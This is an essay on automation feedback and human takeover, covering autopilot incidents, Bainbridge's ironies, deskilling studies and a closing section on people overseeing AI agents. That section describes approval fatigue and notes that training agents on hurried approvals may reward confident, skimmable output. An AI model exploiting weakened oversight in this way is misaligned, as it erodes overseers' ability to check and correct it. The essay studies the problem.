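The crew knew about the engine failure. The flight engineer saw that the engine had not responded, moved its throttle by hand and told the captain it had failed. The captain ordered a restart, and the first officer asked air traffic control for a lower altitude. The NTSB wrote that the captain was "totally cognizant of the engine situation." But he missed its effect on the aircraft and how far the autopilot had to turn the control wheel to contain it. He had known about the failed engine for minutes and did not connect it with the loss of control.

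Norman's version also makes the time look shorter than it was. The investigators counted 3 minutes and 40 seconds between the first effects of the uneven thrust and the disconnection, and judged this more than enough time. The autopilot stayed on for 67 seconds after the wheel reached its limit. For most of that time, the captain's attitude indicator, which shows pitch and bank, displayed a growing bank to the right. He did not see this, although the instrument was directly beside the airspeed indicator.

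Silent compensation explains the period before the wings passed level much better than the period after. In the earlier period, the captain could have checked his attitude and heading carefully and found almost nothing wrong. The small bank was to the left, away from the failed engine, and the heading had changed by only about 4 degrees. Apart from the airspeed, only the wheel showed that control was deteriorating, and pilots, or at least this captain, did not normally include it in their instrument scan. After the wings passed level, the instruments showed the bank, but he was looking elsewhere.

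The automation was partly responsible for the low airspeed. At its weight that day, the aircraft's long-range cruising altitude on three engines was 37,000 feet, but the automation held it at 41,000 as it slowed. As the speed fell, the autopilot had to turn the control wheel further to keep the wings level. This correction also made the aircraft slip sideways, which increased drag and slowed it further. The falling airspeed was the captain's most visible problem, and it kept his attention away from the wheel.

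The NTSB concluded that the probable cause was the captain's preoccupation with the malfunction and his failure to monitor his instruments, and that his over-reliance on the autopilot contributed. The procedure in his training manual for an engine failure with the autopilot on was to add thrust, trim the rudder until the wheel was roughly centred, disconnect the autopilot and finish trimming by hand. He never used the rudder before losing control. The same engine had lost power at high altitude on two flights in the preceding days, and those crews had restarted it at a lower altitude and continued. It is therefore hard to argue that the autopilot made the accident inevitable.

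Still, the investigators agreed with much of what Norman would later argue. They wrote that the autopilot had "effectively masked" the approaching loss of control, and that a captain flying by hand would probably have noticed the uneven forces because he would have had to counteract them. But they drew no conclusion about design. They made no new recommendations, although they urged the FAA to finish a training programme on crew coordination that the NTSB had already asked for.

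An effort alert like the one in the model might have helped. It would have triggered at thirty percent of the autopilot's limit, or about 7 degrees of wheel. The autopilot reached that angle by 10:12:30, more than a minute before it reached its limit and over two minutes before the captain disconnected it. But the aircraft was flying steadily with 6 to 10 degrees of wheel, and the crew already knew about the engine, so they might have dismissed the alert as part of the problem they were working on. A message that the autopilot was close to its limit and could not use the rudder would have been more useful, but it would have left them less time.

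### The fuel leak of 1987

Norman's other example turned out better. It comes from a February 1987 report in NASA's Aviation Safety Reporting System, which collects voluntary reports from the people involved. The captain described levelling off at 35,000 feet. The second officer, who managed the fuel, mentioned that he was feeding all three engines from tank 2 but that the level in tank 3 was dropping. The captain sent him to look at the wing from a cabin window. While he was gone, the captain noticed that the control wheel was turned to the right and told the first officer to switch off the autopilot. The aircraft then showed a tendency to roll. The second officer came back and reported that fuel was streaming from the wing. By then, the leak had left the aircraft about 2,000 pounds (900 kilograms) out of balance.

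The wheel had been turning slowly in front of the two pilots, but according to Norman neither noticed it until the second officer mentioned the fuel. Although his remark didn't identify the leak, it gave the captain a reason to look around, and he then recognized the turning wheel as a sign of trouble. Disconnecting the autopilot was a good test, because the roll that followed showed how much the autopilot had been correcting. The crew expected trouble and had the first officer ready at the controls, whereas the China Airlines captain disconnected his autopilot without knowing how much correction he was about to remove.

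The case rests on one captain's account, and no one can tell how much longer the leak would have gone unnoticed if the second officer had said nothing. Norman assumed it would have been much longer, perhaps until it was too late. That's plausible, but a second officer whose job is to watch the fuel gauges would presumably have looked at them again.

While writing his paper, Norman took part in an informal replay of the leak in a Boeing 727 simulator at NASA's Ames Research Center, with a full outside view and a moving cockpit. The second officer again failed to notice the turned wheel, although he had read the report of the original incident. Ordinary cockpit work had distracted him, and the participants agreed afterwards that the wheel was not a very noticeable cue. This was one informal run, so it can't show how often crews would miss the wheel, but it suggests that telling people about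 the hazard may not be enough.

### Was the information already on display?

A sceptic can fairly object that both crews had the information they needed. The wheel was in plain view on both flights. On the 747, the attitude indicator also worked, and the training manual had a procedure for exactly this failure, based on the position of the wheel. On this view, Norman blames the equipment for a failure of monitoring, and the captain would have ignored another display too.

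David Woods and Nadine Sarter, who studied how airline pilots work with cockpit automation, separated the availability of data from its observability in *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents* (1998). Data is available if it is present somewhere in some form, while its observability depends on how much mental work it takes to extract the meaning. To interpret a turned wheel, the pilot has to remember where it was ten minutes ago, allow for turbulence and recent turns, know how far the autopilot can move it, and think of doing all this while nothing seems wrong. Woods and Sarter also warned about hindsight, because reviewers who know how an accident ended can easily pick out the critical reading among hundreds and ask how anyone missed it.

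The reply is convincing for the wheel but less so for the attitude indicator, which pilots learn to read at a glance. If a captain under pressure can overlook a 45-degree bank on his main instrument, he can also overlook an effort gauge. He needed something to draw his attention away from the airspeed. The first officer told him that the aircraft was banking right, but only at about the time the captain disconnected the autopilot. *Information Management on the Flight Deck of Highly Automated Aircraft* confirms that newer cockpits present more information, most of it visual, so an added gauge would compete with more information for the pilot's attention now than in 1985.

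Researchers could test the sceptic's claim by giving some crews a display of the autopilot's effort and others the standard cockpit, introducing a slow imbalance, and recording how soon each crew noticed it. If the crews with the display noticed no earlier, the sceptic would be right, at least about that display.

### Why more alarms do not solve the problem

Designers often respond to a missed cue by adding an alarm with a fixed threshold, but no single threshold suits all conditions. In rough air, an autopilot may briefly use 30% of its authority every few minutes. In smooth air, using 10% for an hour could mean a leak. An alarm set at 30% will therefore annoy the crew in rough air and come late in smooth air, and raising the threshold to stop the false alarms will delay it further. FAA rules also require a visual and an audible warning when an autopilot disconnects, but by then the autopilot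 may have run out of authority.

Alarms also multiply when one fault damages several systems, which is one of the situations in which Sarter and colleagues expected airliners to still need pilots. When an engine burst on Qantas Flight 32 in 2010, it damaged other parts of the aircraft, and the monitoring equipment reported the consequences separately, in far more messages than a crew could take in at once. Even if each message was accurate, the crew had to work out that they had a common cause, which ones mattered, and which of the attached procedures no longer made sense, such as the one for balancing fuel.

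A fuel-imbalance message solves the narrow problem of the 1987 flight, since it alerts the crew to unequal fuel in the wings. It would not have helped the crew of Qantas 32, who already had too many messages. The China Airlines crew had few warnings, but a failed engine and falling airspeed already occupied their full attention, and an extra warning would have had to compete for it.

Woods and Sarter thought crews needed to know when the automation was having trouble with a situation, when it was taking extreme action or moving towards its limit, and when two controllers were competing for the same part of the aircraft. They suggested a signal that builds up in stages. A sound for every autopilot trim adjustment would give crews too much information, because most adjustments are routine, while a single alarm at the limit would give them too little. They left open difficult questions such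 as how noticeable each stage should be and what it should interrupt, and wanted designers to try prototypes on crews. They also advised against fixing one case at a time, because each fix adds a symbol or a sound, leaving the crew with more data and a harder job.

### Noticing "more than usual"

Norman had conceded that it is easy to write software that monitors the wheel, but hard to handle the next, slightly different fault. An autopilot would need what he called a higher level of awareness, a way of monitoring its own monitoring, to detect in general that it was correcting more than usual.

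General techniques can do some of this without awareness. One technique records how much correction the autopilot normally makes at each speed, weight and level of turbulence, and flags any correction that is unusual for the conditions. The same program can monitor the wheel, the rudder or a pump in a chemical plant, without needing a list of possible causes. It would flag ice on one wing as readily as a fuel leak. Woods and Sarter mention icing and engine trouble as sources of the uneven lift that automation can conceal until late.

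Another technique is to predict each reading from the current settings and compare it with the actual one. In Norman's fuel example, if all three engines draw from tank 2, a simple model of the fuel system predicts that the level in tank 3 will stay constant, so a drop there is suspicious even while the level is well within normal limits. An alarm based only on the amount of fuel in the tank would have missed it. The model has to include the valves and pumps, and someone has to keep it correct as the aircraft changes. The technique also can't detect a fault that leaves every modelled reading as predicted.

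The more a monitor covers, the more false alarms it can produce. Suppose it checks 1,000 readings once a minute and wrongly flags only one check in 10,000. It makes 60,000 checks an hour, so the crew gets an average of six false alerts an hour, and a real alert may look much like the false ones. Cutting this to one false alert in 100 hours would require an error rate of one in six million checks. Designers can get closer to that by waiting until an anomaly has lasted for some time or shows up in several readings, but waiting reduces the early warning that the monitor is meant to provide.

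An unusual correction isn't necessarily dangerous, either. A strong crosswind, a recent change in load or a new pump may require more effort than the records suggest. A crew who hear "unusual control effort" still have to find out why, and if they usually find nothing wrong, they will stop looking. Norman's contrast between one known trend and the general case is still useful, but it is too sharp, because software can detect many deviations that nobody listed beforehand. It is much harder to decide which ones deserve a busy crew's attention and how to describe them.

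### Strong and silent automation

Automation can surprise a crew even when no fault is growing. Woods and Sarter used the term "automation surprise" for situations in which the automatic flight system does something the crew doesn't expect, or fails to do something the crew does expect. For example, the aircraft may fly past the point where the pilot expected it to start descending, or through the altitude where the pilot expected it to level off. Typically, the pilot has entered something that means one thing in the current mode and another in the mode the pilot thinks is active, or the system has changed modes by itself. As the researchers paraphrased them, pilots' most common questions were what the automation was doing, why it had done that, and what it would do next.

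The researchers drew their evidence from surveys, conversations with pilots and instructors, incident reports and simulated flights. Surprises were most likely when automation acted without an immediate instruction, when its users didn't fully understand how it worked, and when it gave weak feedback about its present and future behaviour. Crews seldom discovered a misunderstanding from the displays. They usually noticed it when the aircraft did something odd, which may be too late in a descent towards high ground. As the researchers acknowledged, most of these misunderstandings had no serious consequences, because pilots caught them or the situation left room for error. Their work therefore doesn't show that surprises are a leading cause of accidents.

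People in this field call such automation "strong and silent" because it can do a lot on its own authority but gives little sign of what it is doing. *Wrong, Strong, and Silent* adds the case in which the automation's model of the world is also false. The 747's autopilot was strong and silent but not wrong in that sense, since it measured the bank correctly and applied the right correction until it could correct no further. *Not Automation Failures, but Automation Interface Failures* (2024) examines such cases, in which automation "performs as designed" and an accident still follows. It argues that the main task of human factors specialists is to specify how the interface conveys the automation's state and behaviour, both in these cases and in outright failures.

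In *How Automation Behaviors Helped and Hindered Abnormal Operations* (2025), Rayo and colleagues re-analysed eighteen aviation events using a method they call automation-centred process tracing. They followed the automation through each event to see how its behaviour helped, hindered or contributed. They also examined how mismatches between what people and machines were doing and what the situation required arose and were resolved. Ordinary investigations often focus instead on where the pilots went wrong. Woods (2025) sets out the findings in *Risks Out-of-Control When AI Agents Misbehave and Fail to Coordinate*.

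The study found that silent compensation can involve several systems, with one automatic system hiding another's misbehaviour or wrong settings. By compensating for the misbehaviour, it can also carry the aircraft into an unusual state from which the crew will find it harder to recover. Equipment meant to deal with failures can itself fail. A missed fault can delay or mislead the crew's diagnosis, and a false alert can prompt them to do the wrong thing. Too many alerts can also hide the cue that would have explained the others.

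In a case like China Airlines, a pilot needs to know how hard one autopilot is working. When several systems are connected, the crew also needs to know which system is reacting to which, because the system showing a large correction may be healthy and the one causing the trouble may look normal. Woods draws a related point from the study, that people who monitor automation that is itself monitoring automation need information that older displays were not designed to show.

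Rayo and colleagues also found that crews could be unsure which person or system controlled a given function, and that the automation could change its configuration without making the change clear. Difficulty managing these changes could make transfers of control "bumpy, large, and late." The captain of the 747 likewise took over late, at a 64-degree bank, and had to replace a large correction he did not know existed.

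The study can't show how often automation hides a fault, or how often it corrects one so well that no incident follows, because its eighteen events were chosen because something abnormal happened. The findings do make it difficult to treat the 747 case as a peculiarity of 1980s autopilots. The study also found that crews played a central part in resolving the automation's misbehaviour, usually by changing which systems were on and what each was doing. To do that, they had to understand the situation before they ran out of time.

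## Taking over when partial automation fails

Norman's third premise was that, under partial automation, a person has to take over when the equipment reaches its limits. His fourth was that people can take over in time only if something has kept them up to date.

The third premise has exceptions. Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, pointed out that equipment can shut itself down where doing so is simple and cheap. But a failure in a nuclear reactor may develop within seconds, too fast for any operator to respond. She thought such a plant needed a reliable automatic response, and that nobody should build it without one if the consequences of failure were unacceptable. Human takeover matters most when the process can't simply stop but people have a little time to act, as they usually do in an aircraft.

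### Bainbridge's ironies

Bainbridge used "irony" to mean a result directly opposite to the one people expected. Designers may see the operator as unreliable and try to remove him, yet their own errors can be a major source of trouble. Designers also leave the operator the tasks they can't work out how to automate. These tasks may be an arbitrary collection, and the designers may have given little thought to helping him do them.

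Physical skills also fade without use, so an experienced operator who has only been monitoring a process may control it like a beginner when he takes over. He once could move the process to a new level smoothly and with few actions, but now he may overshoot and make it swing back and forth. He may then be unable to tell whether the original fault or his own correction is causing the swings. His knowledge of the plant fades too, since people best remember what they use often. Bainbridge worried that the automated plants of her day relied on the skills of former manual operators, which the next generation would never acquire.

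Operators also have to watch for rare events. Bainbridge cited laboratory studies showing that after about half an hour, even highly motivated people can't keep their visual attention on a display where almost nothing happens. An automatic alarm therefore has to monitor for these events, and someone has to notice if the alarm fails. Keeping a log doesn't solve this, because people can write down numbers without taking them in. Operators may also be unable to check the computer's decisions, since managers often install it because it decides faster and weighs more factors than they can.

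Finally, Bainbridge noted that manual operators might come into the control room 15 to 30 minutes early to get a feel for the process. An operator who takes over in an emergency has no time to do this, and the process is probably already behaving abnormally. He is also likely to have less skill and more work than usual, when he needs the opposite.

Bainbridge concluded that the most successful automated systems, which rarely need a person to intervene, may need the greatest investment in operator training. But no simulator can reproduce an unknown fault, so she wanted training to teach general strategies. She found it ironic that employers trained operators to follow instructions and then relied on them to supply intelligence. Hollnagel and Dekker (2024), in *The ironies of ‘human factors’*, similarly argue that departing from procedures can be safer in situations the procedures' writers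 never imagined.

Bainbridge's paper was a short argument based on other people's research. Later experiments tested three parts of that argument. An operator may have lost track of the situation, stopped checking the automation, or lost the skill to do the job. These problems are easy to confuse because each leads to a poor takeover. Better feedback would help most when the operator has lost track of the situation and least when the operator has lost the skill.

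### Losing track of the situation

Human factors researchers use "situation awareness" for a person's grasp of what is going on and what it means. In an experiment published in 1995, people did a navigation task with an expert system, a program that makes or recommends decisions. When the program failed, lower awareness was associated with slower decisions. How much awareness people lost depended strongly on how much control they had kept while the program was working. This supports Norman's fourth premise, although slow decisions in a laboratory don't show that crashes would follow in real operations.

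Automation doesn't always reduce awareness. Bainbridge described a study in which pilots using an autopilot reported planning less deeply when conditions outside the aircraft were abnormal, presumably because the autopilot was dealing with them, but planning more when the aircraft itself had an emergency. The researchers suggested that the autopilot had freed the pilots from steering and given them time to think. The crew of Qantas Flight 32 also needed time to work through their messages, and an autopilot can provide it by holding the aircraft steady.

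### Trusting the automation too much

Operators may also lose track because they have stopped checking. Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993) reported the first experimental evidence that this "complacency" harms performance. They asked people to watch for failures of an automated monitoring system, sometimes alongside other tasks. People who had other tasks missed more failures when the automation's reliability was constant than when it varied. When monitoring was their only task, people detected failures very efficiently, and it made no difference whether reliability varied.

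This result qualifies Bainbridge's claim that monitoring for rare faults is humanly impossible. People could do it during an experiment if nothing else competed for their attention. But pilots and plant operators nearly always have other work, and they may wait years for a failure that a volunteer sees within an hour.

According to the review *Complacency and bias in human use of automation*, experts as well as novices become complacent, and simple practice does not overcome it. The review also found that neither training nor instructions prevent automation bias, in which people follow a decision aid's wrong advice or miss a problem because the aid failed to report it. Teams are prone to this bias too. An investigator may be right that a crew should have monitored better, but telling the next crew to pay attention probably won't be enough.

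Drivers have many distractions and much less time to respond than pilots. In *The Human Side of Automation*, Norman pointed out that an airliner in trouble is usually miles up, with minutes to respond and a crew that trains regularly in simulators. A driver may have one or two seconds, and has probably had no training since passing the driving test. At 60 mph, a driver who needs five seconds to look up, understand the road and take the wheel travels about 450 feet (135 metres) in that time.

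Whether the driver has been watching the road therefore matters a great deal. The review *Effects of adaptive cruise control and highly automated driving* (2014) compares adaptive cruise control, which adjusts the car's speed to traffic, with highly automated driving. With either system, drivers who took up other tasks were less aware of the situation than people driving manually. Adaptive cruise control still requires the driver to pay attention to the road, whereas highly automated driving allows the driver to do something else.

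Evidence on what drivers do with this freedom is mixed. *Effect of Partially Automated Driving on Mental Workload* (Vasta and Biondi, 2025) notes that some studies found drivers looking away from the road much more often when partial automation was on, while others did not. Findings on mental workload also conflict. Norman told his audience in 2014 that decades of research had shown that drivers "will not be attending". That is too strong a claim about all drivers, but a car that gives two seconds' warning depends on nearly all of them paying attention.

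### Air France Flight 447

The best-known failed takeover happened on Air France Flight 447. On 1 June 2009 the Airbus A330 was cruising at 35,000 feet from Rio de Janeiro to Paris when ice crystals blocked the tubes that measure airspeed. The autopilot and automatic thrust disconnected, and the copilot at the controls pulled the nose up. The airspeed readings came back within about a minute, but the aircraft climbed to about 38,000 feet and stalled, meaning its wings met the air at too steep an angle to hold it up. It hit the Atlantic less than four and a half minutes after the autopilot disconnected, killing all 228 people on board.

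An alarm alerted the crew as soon as the autopilot disconnected, and the autopilot had not been hiding a slowly growing fault, so silent compensation does not explain this accident. The crew then had to fly by hand at high altitude without reliable airspeed, which the French investigators found the copilots had not been trained to do. Feedback played a part later, when the measured airspeed became so low that the computers rejected it as invalid and the stall warning stopped. When the pilot lowered the nose, as he should have, the warning started again.

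### What pilots forget

*The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit* (Casner, Geven and colleagues, 2014) tested a similar failure with 16 working Boeing 747-400 pilots, who averaged nearly 18,000 flying hours. The researchers put them in a simulator and took away different parts of the automation. A second pilot carried out routine tasks on request but gave no advice.

The pilots could still fly by hand reasonably well, though only two of the 16 said they even sometimes practised with both the autopilot and the flight director off. A flight director shows the pilot which control movements to make. With both off during the arrival, the pilots strayed from the assigned course once in 48 opportunities and from the assigned altitude five times in 48. This is better than Bainbridge might have expected. The researchers compared this result with a 1971 experiment in which pilots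 who had not flown for four months kept most of their hand-eye skills but lost much of their ability to remember procedures and keep track of a flight.

The pilots did worse at navigation. They had all learned to navigate with radio beacons, but none now practised without the flight management computer. With the computer unavailable, four failed to set the final approach course, three descended below the published minimum altitude, and six flew the wrong heading after abandoning the landing. Only one completed the exercise without an error. Almost all could still tune the equipment and reach the beacon, but they had trouble keeping track of where they were and what they had to do next.

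The researchers then switched off the warnings that normally identify instrument faults and made every airspeed display in the cockpit wrong. All 16 pilots said something was wrong and 15 diagnosed the problem, but 15 also let the aircraft slow until the stall warning went off. Unlike the Air France copilot, 14 lowered the nose at the first warning, but only five added thrust. Half the pilots had at most two stall warnings, and the rest had between four and 13.

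This result suggests that Norman's fourth premise is incomplete. Knowing that something is wrong helps a pilot begin a takeover, but the pilot still has to know what to do. Some of the 15 may have found the cause only after the first warning, so earlier feedback might have helped them. It would not have helped the pilots who forgot to set the approach course, because the course was printed on the chart in front of them.

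About every two minutes, an experimenter asked the pilots what they were thinking about. When the automation was flying, they were thinking about something unrelated to the flight 20% of the time, compared with 7% when they flew with both the autopilot and the flight director off. Pilots whose minds wandered more made more navigation errors (a correlation of 0.56) and had more stall warnings (0.76). Casner and colleagues suggested that pilots keep their skills by following along while the automation works and lose them by thinking about other things.

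That explanation fits, but the experiment can't establish it because the researchers had no earlier scores for these pilots and no comparison group that had flown without automation. A pilot whose mind wanders may also be a less careful pilot in general. Pilots who reported at least some recurrent training with puzzling instruments did no better in the instrument failures. The researchers thought such training might cover only a few familiar faults.

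Hand-flying skills can also fade without practice. In *A flight simulator study to evaluate manual flying skills of airline pilots*, Haslbeck, Kirchner and colleagues (2014) had 57 Airbus pilots fly a 45-minute approach and landing without the flight director. Practice and training made a significant difference to how well they flew. Casner and colleagues found no link between recent practice and hand-flying performance, but they tested only 16 pilots and could easily have missed one.

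### Doctors who had used AI

A study of doctors in Poland provides the before-and-after comparison that the pilot study lacked. During a colonoscopy, a doctor examines the bowel with a camera and looks for adenomas, growths that can turn into cancer. AI software can mark suspicious spots on the screen. Four centres introduced such software in late 2021 and then used it on some days but not others. *Endoscopist deskilling risk after exposure to artificial intelligence in colonoscopy* (Budzyń, Romańczyk and colleagues, 2025) compares colonoscopies done without the software in the three months before its introduction with those done without it in the three months after.

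The 19 doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients before and 22.4% of 648 afterwards, a drop of 6 percentage points (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 10.5). The later patients were slightly younger, which would lower the figure, and more of them were men, which would raise it. After adjustment for age and sex, the odds of finding an adenoma were still 31% lower. The average number of advanced adenomas per procedure did not change.

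The doctors were not randomly assigned to use AI, so something else may have changed between the two periods. *Augmentation or erosion?*, a review of AI and clinical reasoning, lists the season, patient mix and trends over time as possible explanations. Its search found no other direct study of whether doctors lose skill after using AI. Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI quoted in *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (Science Media Centre Spain, 2025), also warned against blaming AI alone.

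Even if AI was responsible, its effect may have been closer to complacency than to lost skill. These doctors had each done more than 2,000 colonoscopies and averaged nearly 28 years of experience. It would be odd for them to forget how to recognise an adenoma in three months, while still using the software on other days. They may have become used to waiting for the software to mark things, and searched less thoroughly when it was off. That habit might wear off quickly.

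A Norwegian trial found no such drop. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy among endoscopists*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) followed 13 doctors through 5,013 colonoscopies before they used AI, while they used it, and after it was removed. They counted the procedures in which a doctor found at least one polyp of 5 millimetres or more.

| Doctors | Before AI | With AI | After AI |
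|---|---|---|---|
| Six experienced | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |
| Seven inexperienced | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |

The inexperienced doctors did better with AI, and neither group changed significantly between the first and last phases. An editorial on a separate study by Okumura and colleagues, *Long-term learning and not deskilling*, also called that study's findings reassuring.

The Norwegian result is compatible with the Polish one. AI gave the experienced Norwegian doctors no measurable help, so they may never have come to depend on it. The Norwegian trial also didn't count polyps smaller than 5 millimetres. In a study of 17,604 colonoscopies, *Exploring the influence of endoscopist characteristics and artificial intelligence on adenoma detection*, AI mainly helped doctors find very small growths. The Norwegian trial would have missed any decline in doctors' ability to find those without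 AI. Three of its inexperienced doctors also did 25 or fewer procedures in the last phase. Together, the Polish and Norwegian studies suggest that doctors' performance may drop after they use AI, but that this isn't inevitable.

### People who oversee AI agents

A language-model agent is an AI system built on a language model that uses tools to carry out multi-step tasks, such as writing and running code. A common safeguard is to have a person approve its actions. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that overseeing agents this way weakens the abilities that oversight requires.

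An agent produces plans, tool calls and results faster than a person can read them, and it repeatedly asks for permission to continue. The person begins to approve without looking closely, which Mitchell and colleagues call approval fatigue. The person's skills also get less practice because the agent now does the work. Mitchell and colleagues add a danger that autopilots do not present, which is that developers may use people's approvals to train later versions of the agent. If tired people approve whatever sounds confident and is easy to skim, training may reward the agent for producing more of it, which further weakens the next round of oversight.

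Only some of the evidence for this comes from measurement. Mitchell and colleagues cite the Polish colonoscopy study and an experiment that recorded people's brain activity as they wrote essays, which found less connectivity between brain regions in those who used a language model. Neither study involved people supervising an agent. The brain recordings also don't establish that the writers had lost an ability, because they were made during assisted writing, when one would expect people to do less mental work.

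The evidence closest to the subject is a 2026 study of experienced software developers who oversaw coding agents. They took shortcuts, such as treating an agent's plan as a reliable guide to what it would do and assuming that code was correct if it passed its tests. This is direct evidence that oversight was weak, but not that it had weakened over time. To show that people feel disengaged, Mitchell and colleagues rely on self-reports, including a developer's blog, an anonymous Reddit post and a Substack essay about AI note-taking software for doctors. The rest of the case is largely an analogy with older automation, based on Bainbridge and the 1995 navigation experiment.

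The analogy is reasonable but has limits. An agent that stops for approval will usually wait, so its supervisor has time that the Air France crew did not have. The supervisor's difficulty is the amount of material to check. Mitchell and colleagues also consider the objection that people will adapt to agents as they adapted to search engines. They reply that a search engine gives people results to judge, while an agent takes actions that people must authorise, and that agents are changing too fast for people to catch up. This explains why adaptation should be hard, but showing that people fail to adapt would require following the same supervisors for months. Mitchell and colleagues suggest planting known errors in an agent's work to see whether its supervisor catches them, which would be a good way to measure how supervisors change over that time. They do not cite the Norwegian trial, which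 weakens the most concrete part of their case.

### Is a middle level of automation the worst?

Norman's advice implied that a middle level of automation is the worst, but other researchers thought nearly the opposite. *Level of automation effects on performance, situation awareness and workload* (1999) describes intermediate levels as a way to keep operators involved, so that they stay aware of the situation and can take over more easily.

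By 2014, researchers had pooled 18 experiments that each compared at least two degrees of automation. They counted automation as greater if it did more at a given stage of a task or covered later stages. The four stages were gathering information, analysing it, choosing an action and carrying it out. For each experiment, they ranked the conditions from least to most automated and compared this order with the order of the results. A rank correlation of +1 means the two orders match perfectly, −1 that they are reversed, and 0 that they show no consistent relation.

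| Outcome | Experiments | Average correlation with more automation |
|---|---|---|
| Routine performance | 16 | +0.51 |
| Manual performance after a failure | 9 | −0.34 |
| Workload, as people rated it | 12 | −0.24 |
| Situation awareness | 11 | −0.29 |

More automation generally improved routine work but made people worse at taking over when it failed. The reduction in workload fell just short of statistical significance. Awareness fell with more automation in five experiments, did not change in four and rose in two.

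The trade-off seemed steepest when automation went from analysing information to choosing the action. In the six experiments that covered this change, the degree of automation had a correlation of +0.68 with routine performance and −0.90 with performance after a failure. The second figure is less reliable than it looks, because only two of the six experiments measured manual performance after a failure. Still, it agrees with the 1995 experiment, since people who continue to choose the actions have to keep thinking about the situation.

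Most of the participants were students, and the method recorded whether a difference was significant but not how large it was. Jamieson and Skraaning thought the selection of studies was reasonable, but they doubt that such experiments can predict performance in complex systems at all. They consider complex systems fundamentally different from simple ones and essentially unpredictable. The trend is therefore better evidence about a general risk than about any particular cockpit or plant.

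The pooled results contradict the advice to choose a medium level of automation, since no level gave the benefits without the drawbacks. They support Norman's view that the middle range becomes more dangerous as the automation does more, at least when it fails. Takeovers tended to get worse all the way up the scale, not just in the middle, but this fits his view because a person still had to take over from even the most automated system tested. Norman's "full automation" leaves nobody to take over, so every level tested above manual control belongs to his middle range.

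In 2014, Norman used a scale from the US road safety agency that runs from level 0, a car with no automation, to level 4, a car that drives the whole trip without needing its occupants. He saw the difficulties in levels 1, 2 and 3, and called full automation good but the path to it dangerous. Driverless taxis show that level 4 is achievable in some cities, although remote staff still help them occasionally.

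### When rarer failures are worth harder takeovers

Norman also conceded in 2014 that automation would reduce the number of accidents and injuries even before it was complete, but he expected the remaining accidents to be worse, with many vehicles and a high injury rate. Automation can make every takeover harder and still reduce total harm if it makes takeovers rare enough.

A simple model shows when that happens. Let *a* be the share of difficult situations that the automation handles correctly, and let people mishandle a fraction *b* + *c* × *a* of the rest. Here *b* is their error rate with no automation, and *c* is how much it rises as automation takes over. The total share mishandled is then

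(1 − *a*) × (*b* + *c* × *a*).

The table uses invented figures for 1,000 difficult situations, with *b* at 1%. People's skills decline slowly in one column (*c* = 1%) and steeply in the other (*c* = 9%).

| Share handled by automation | Situations left to people | Mishandled, slow decline | Mishandled, steep decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1,000 | 10 | 10 |
| 50% | 500 | 7.5 | 27.5 |
| 90% | 100 | 1.9 | 9.1 |
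| 99% | 10 | 0.2 | 1.0 |

If people's performance declines slowly as automation increases, every increase in automation helps. If it declines steeply, automating half of situations does nearly three times as much harm as automating none, but automating 90% does slightly less harm than automating none. Some middle level of automation is worse than none only if *c* is greater than *b*, which means that people's error rate would more than double as automation approached completeness. Norman's claim that automation is most dangerous when it is mostly complete can therefore be true of each takeover without being true of the total harm. The model leaves out emergencies that the automation itself causes, such as the one on Qantas Flight 72, which would raise the totals.

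Colonoscopy studies provide real figures for a rough version of this calculation. Budzyń and colleagues cite a pooled analysis of 20 randomised trials in which AI raised the adenoma detection rate by 8.1 percentage points. If doctors gain 8.1 points when AI is on and lose 6 when it is off, they find adenomas in more patients overall as long as AI is on for more than about 43% of procedures. The gain may be smaller in ordinary practice. In the study of 17,604 colonoscopies, doctors found adenomas in 29.5% of patients with AI and 27.3% without. With that gain of 2.2 points, AI would have to be on for about 73% of procedures to offset the loss.

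Both estimates assume that the studies measured the gain and the loss from the same starting point. If the doctors in the comparison groups had already become worse at working without AI, part of the apparent gain only restores what they had lost. In addition, most of the extra growths found with AI are small. AI did not increase detection of advanced adenomas in the larger study, and according to *Human-machine collaboration in colorectal cancer screening*, a review, long-term studies have not yet established whether finding more very small polyps reduces deaths from cancer.

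A hospital can also leave the software on for every patient, so its doctors rarely have to work without it. Pilots don't have that choice, because an autopilot tends to disconnect when something goes wrong, such as ice blocking a sensor. They may then have to use their least practised skills in the most demanding conditions.

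## How human crews keep one another informed

Norman's fifth premise was that people who share a task keep one another up to date as they work, largely through informal talk. He wrote that this feedback "occurs naturally among human operators," and he judged the autopilot against that standard. If human crews often stay silent too, the gap between them and the autopilot is smaller than he thought.

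### The autopilot and the first officer

In a pair of thought experiments, Norman compared a silent autopilot with a first officer who, as a fault slowly developed, would say something like "I seem to be correcting this thing more and more."

Both cases in the comparison involve the same aircraft and fault, and in both the captain has let go of the controls. But the two partners differ in more than how they talk to the captain. A first officer who holds the wheel against a growing force feels it in their arms and can answer the captain's questions.

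An experiment would need four conditions to separate the effect of commenting from other differences between a first officer and an autopilot: a first officer who comments, a first officer who says nothing, an autopilot that comments and an autopilot that doesn't. If Norman is right, captains should find the fault earlier with either partner that comments than with either silent one. Norman's paper gives no results from the formal study he was planning, so this remains a prediction.

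The prediction also depends on the first officer noticing the problem and mentioning it, and on the captain taking the remark seriously. If each of these happens independently 90% of the time, the warning works about 73% of the time. If the first officer speaks up only half the time and the other two rates stay at 90%, it works about 40% of the time.

In Norman's example, speaking up is easy because the first officer is flying and only has to report a difficulty to the captain. If the captain were flying and the first officer saw the wheel turning further and further, the first officer would have to question a superior's flying. This arrangement is just as common, because the two pilots usually take turns flying (Becker and Ayton, 2024, *Effects of Flight Crew Role Assignment on Aviation Accidents and Incidents*).

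### What crew talk does

Norman based his account of crew talk on the work of Edwin Hutchins, a colleague at San Diego who shared his NASA grant. Hutchins had studied the team that worked out a US Navy ship's position near land. Sailors on each side of the ship sighted landmarks and reported their compass bearings over a telephone line. One sailor wrote the bearings down and another drew them as lines on a chart. Two lines give a position, but the team took a third bearing as a check. The position was probably right if the three lines nearly met at a point, but a large triangle meant that someone had probably made a mistake.

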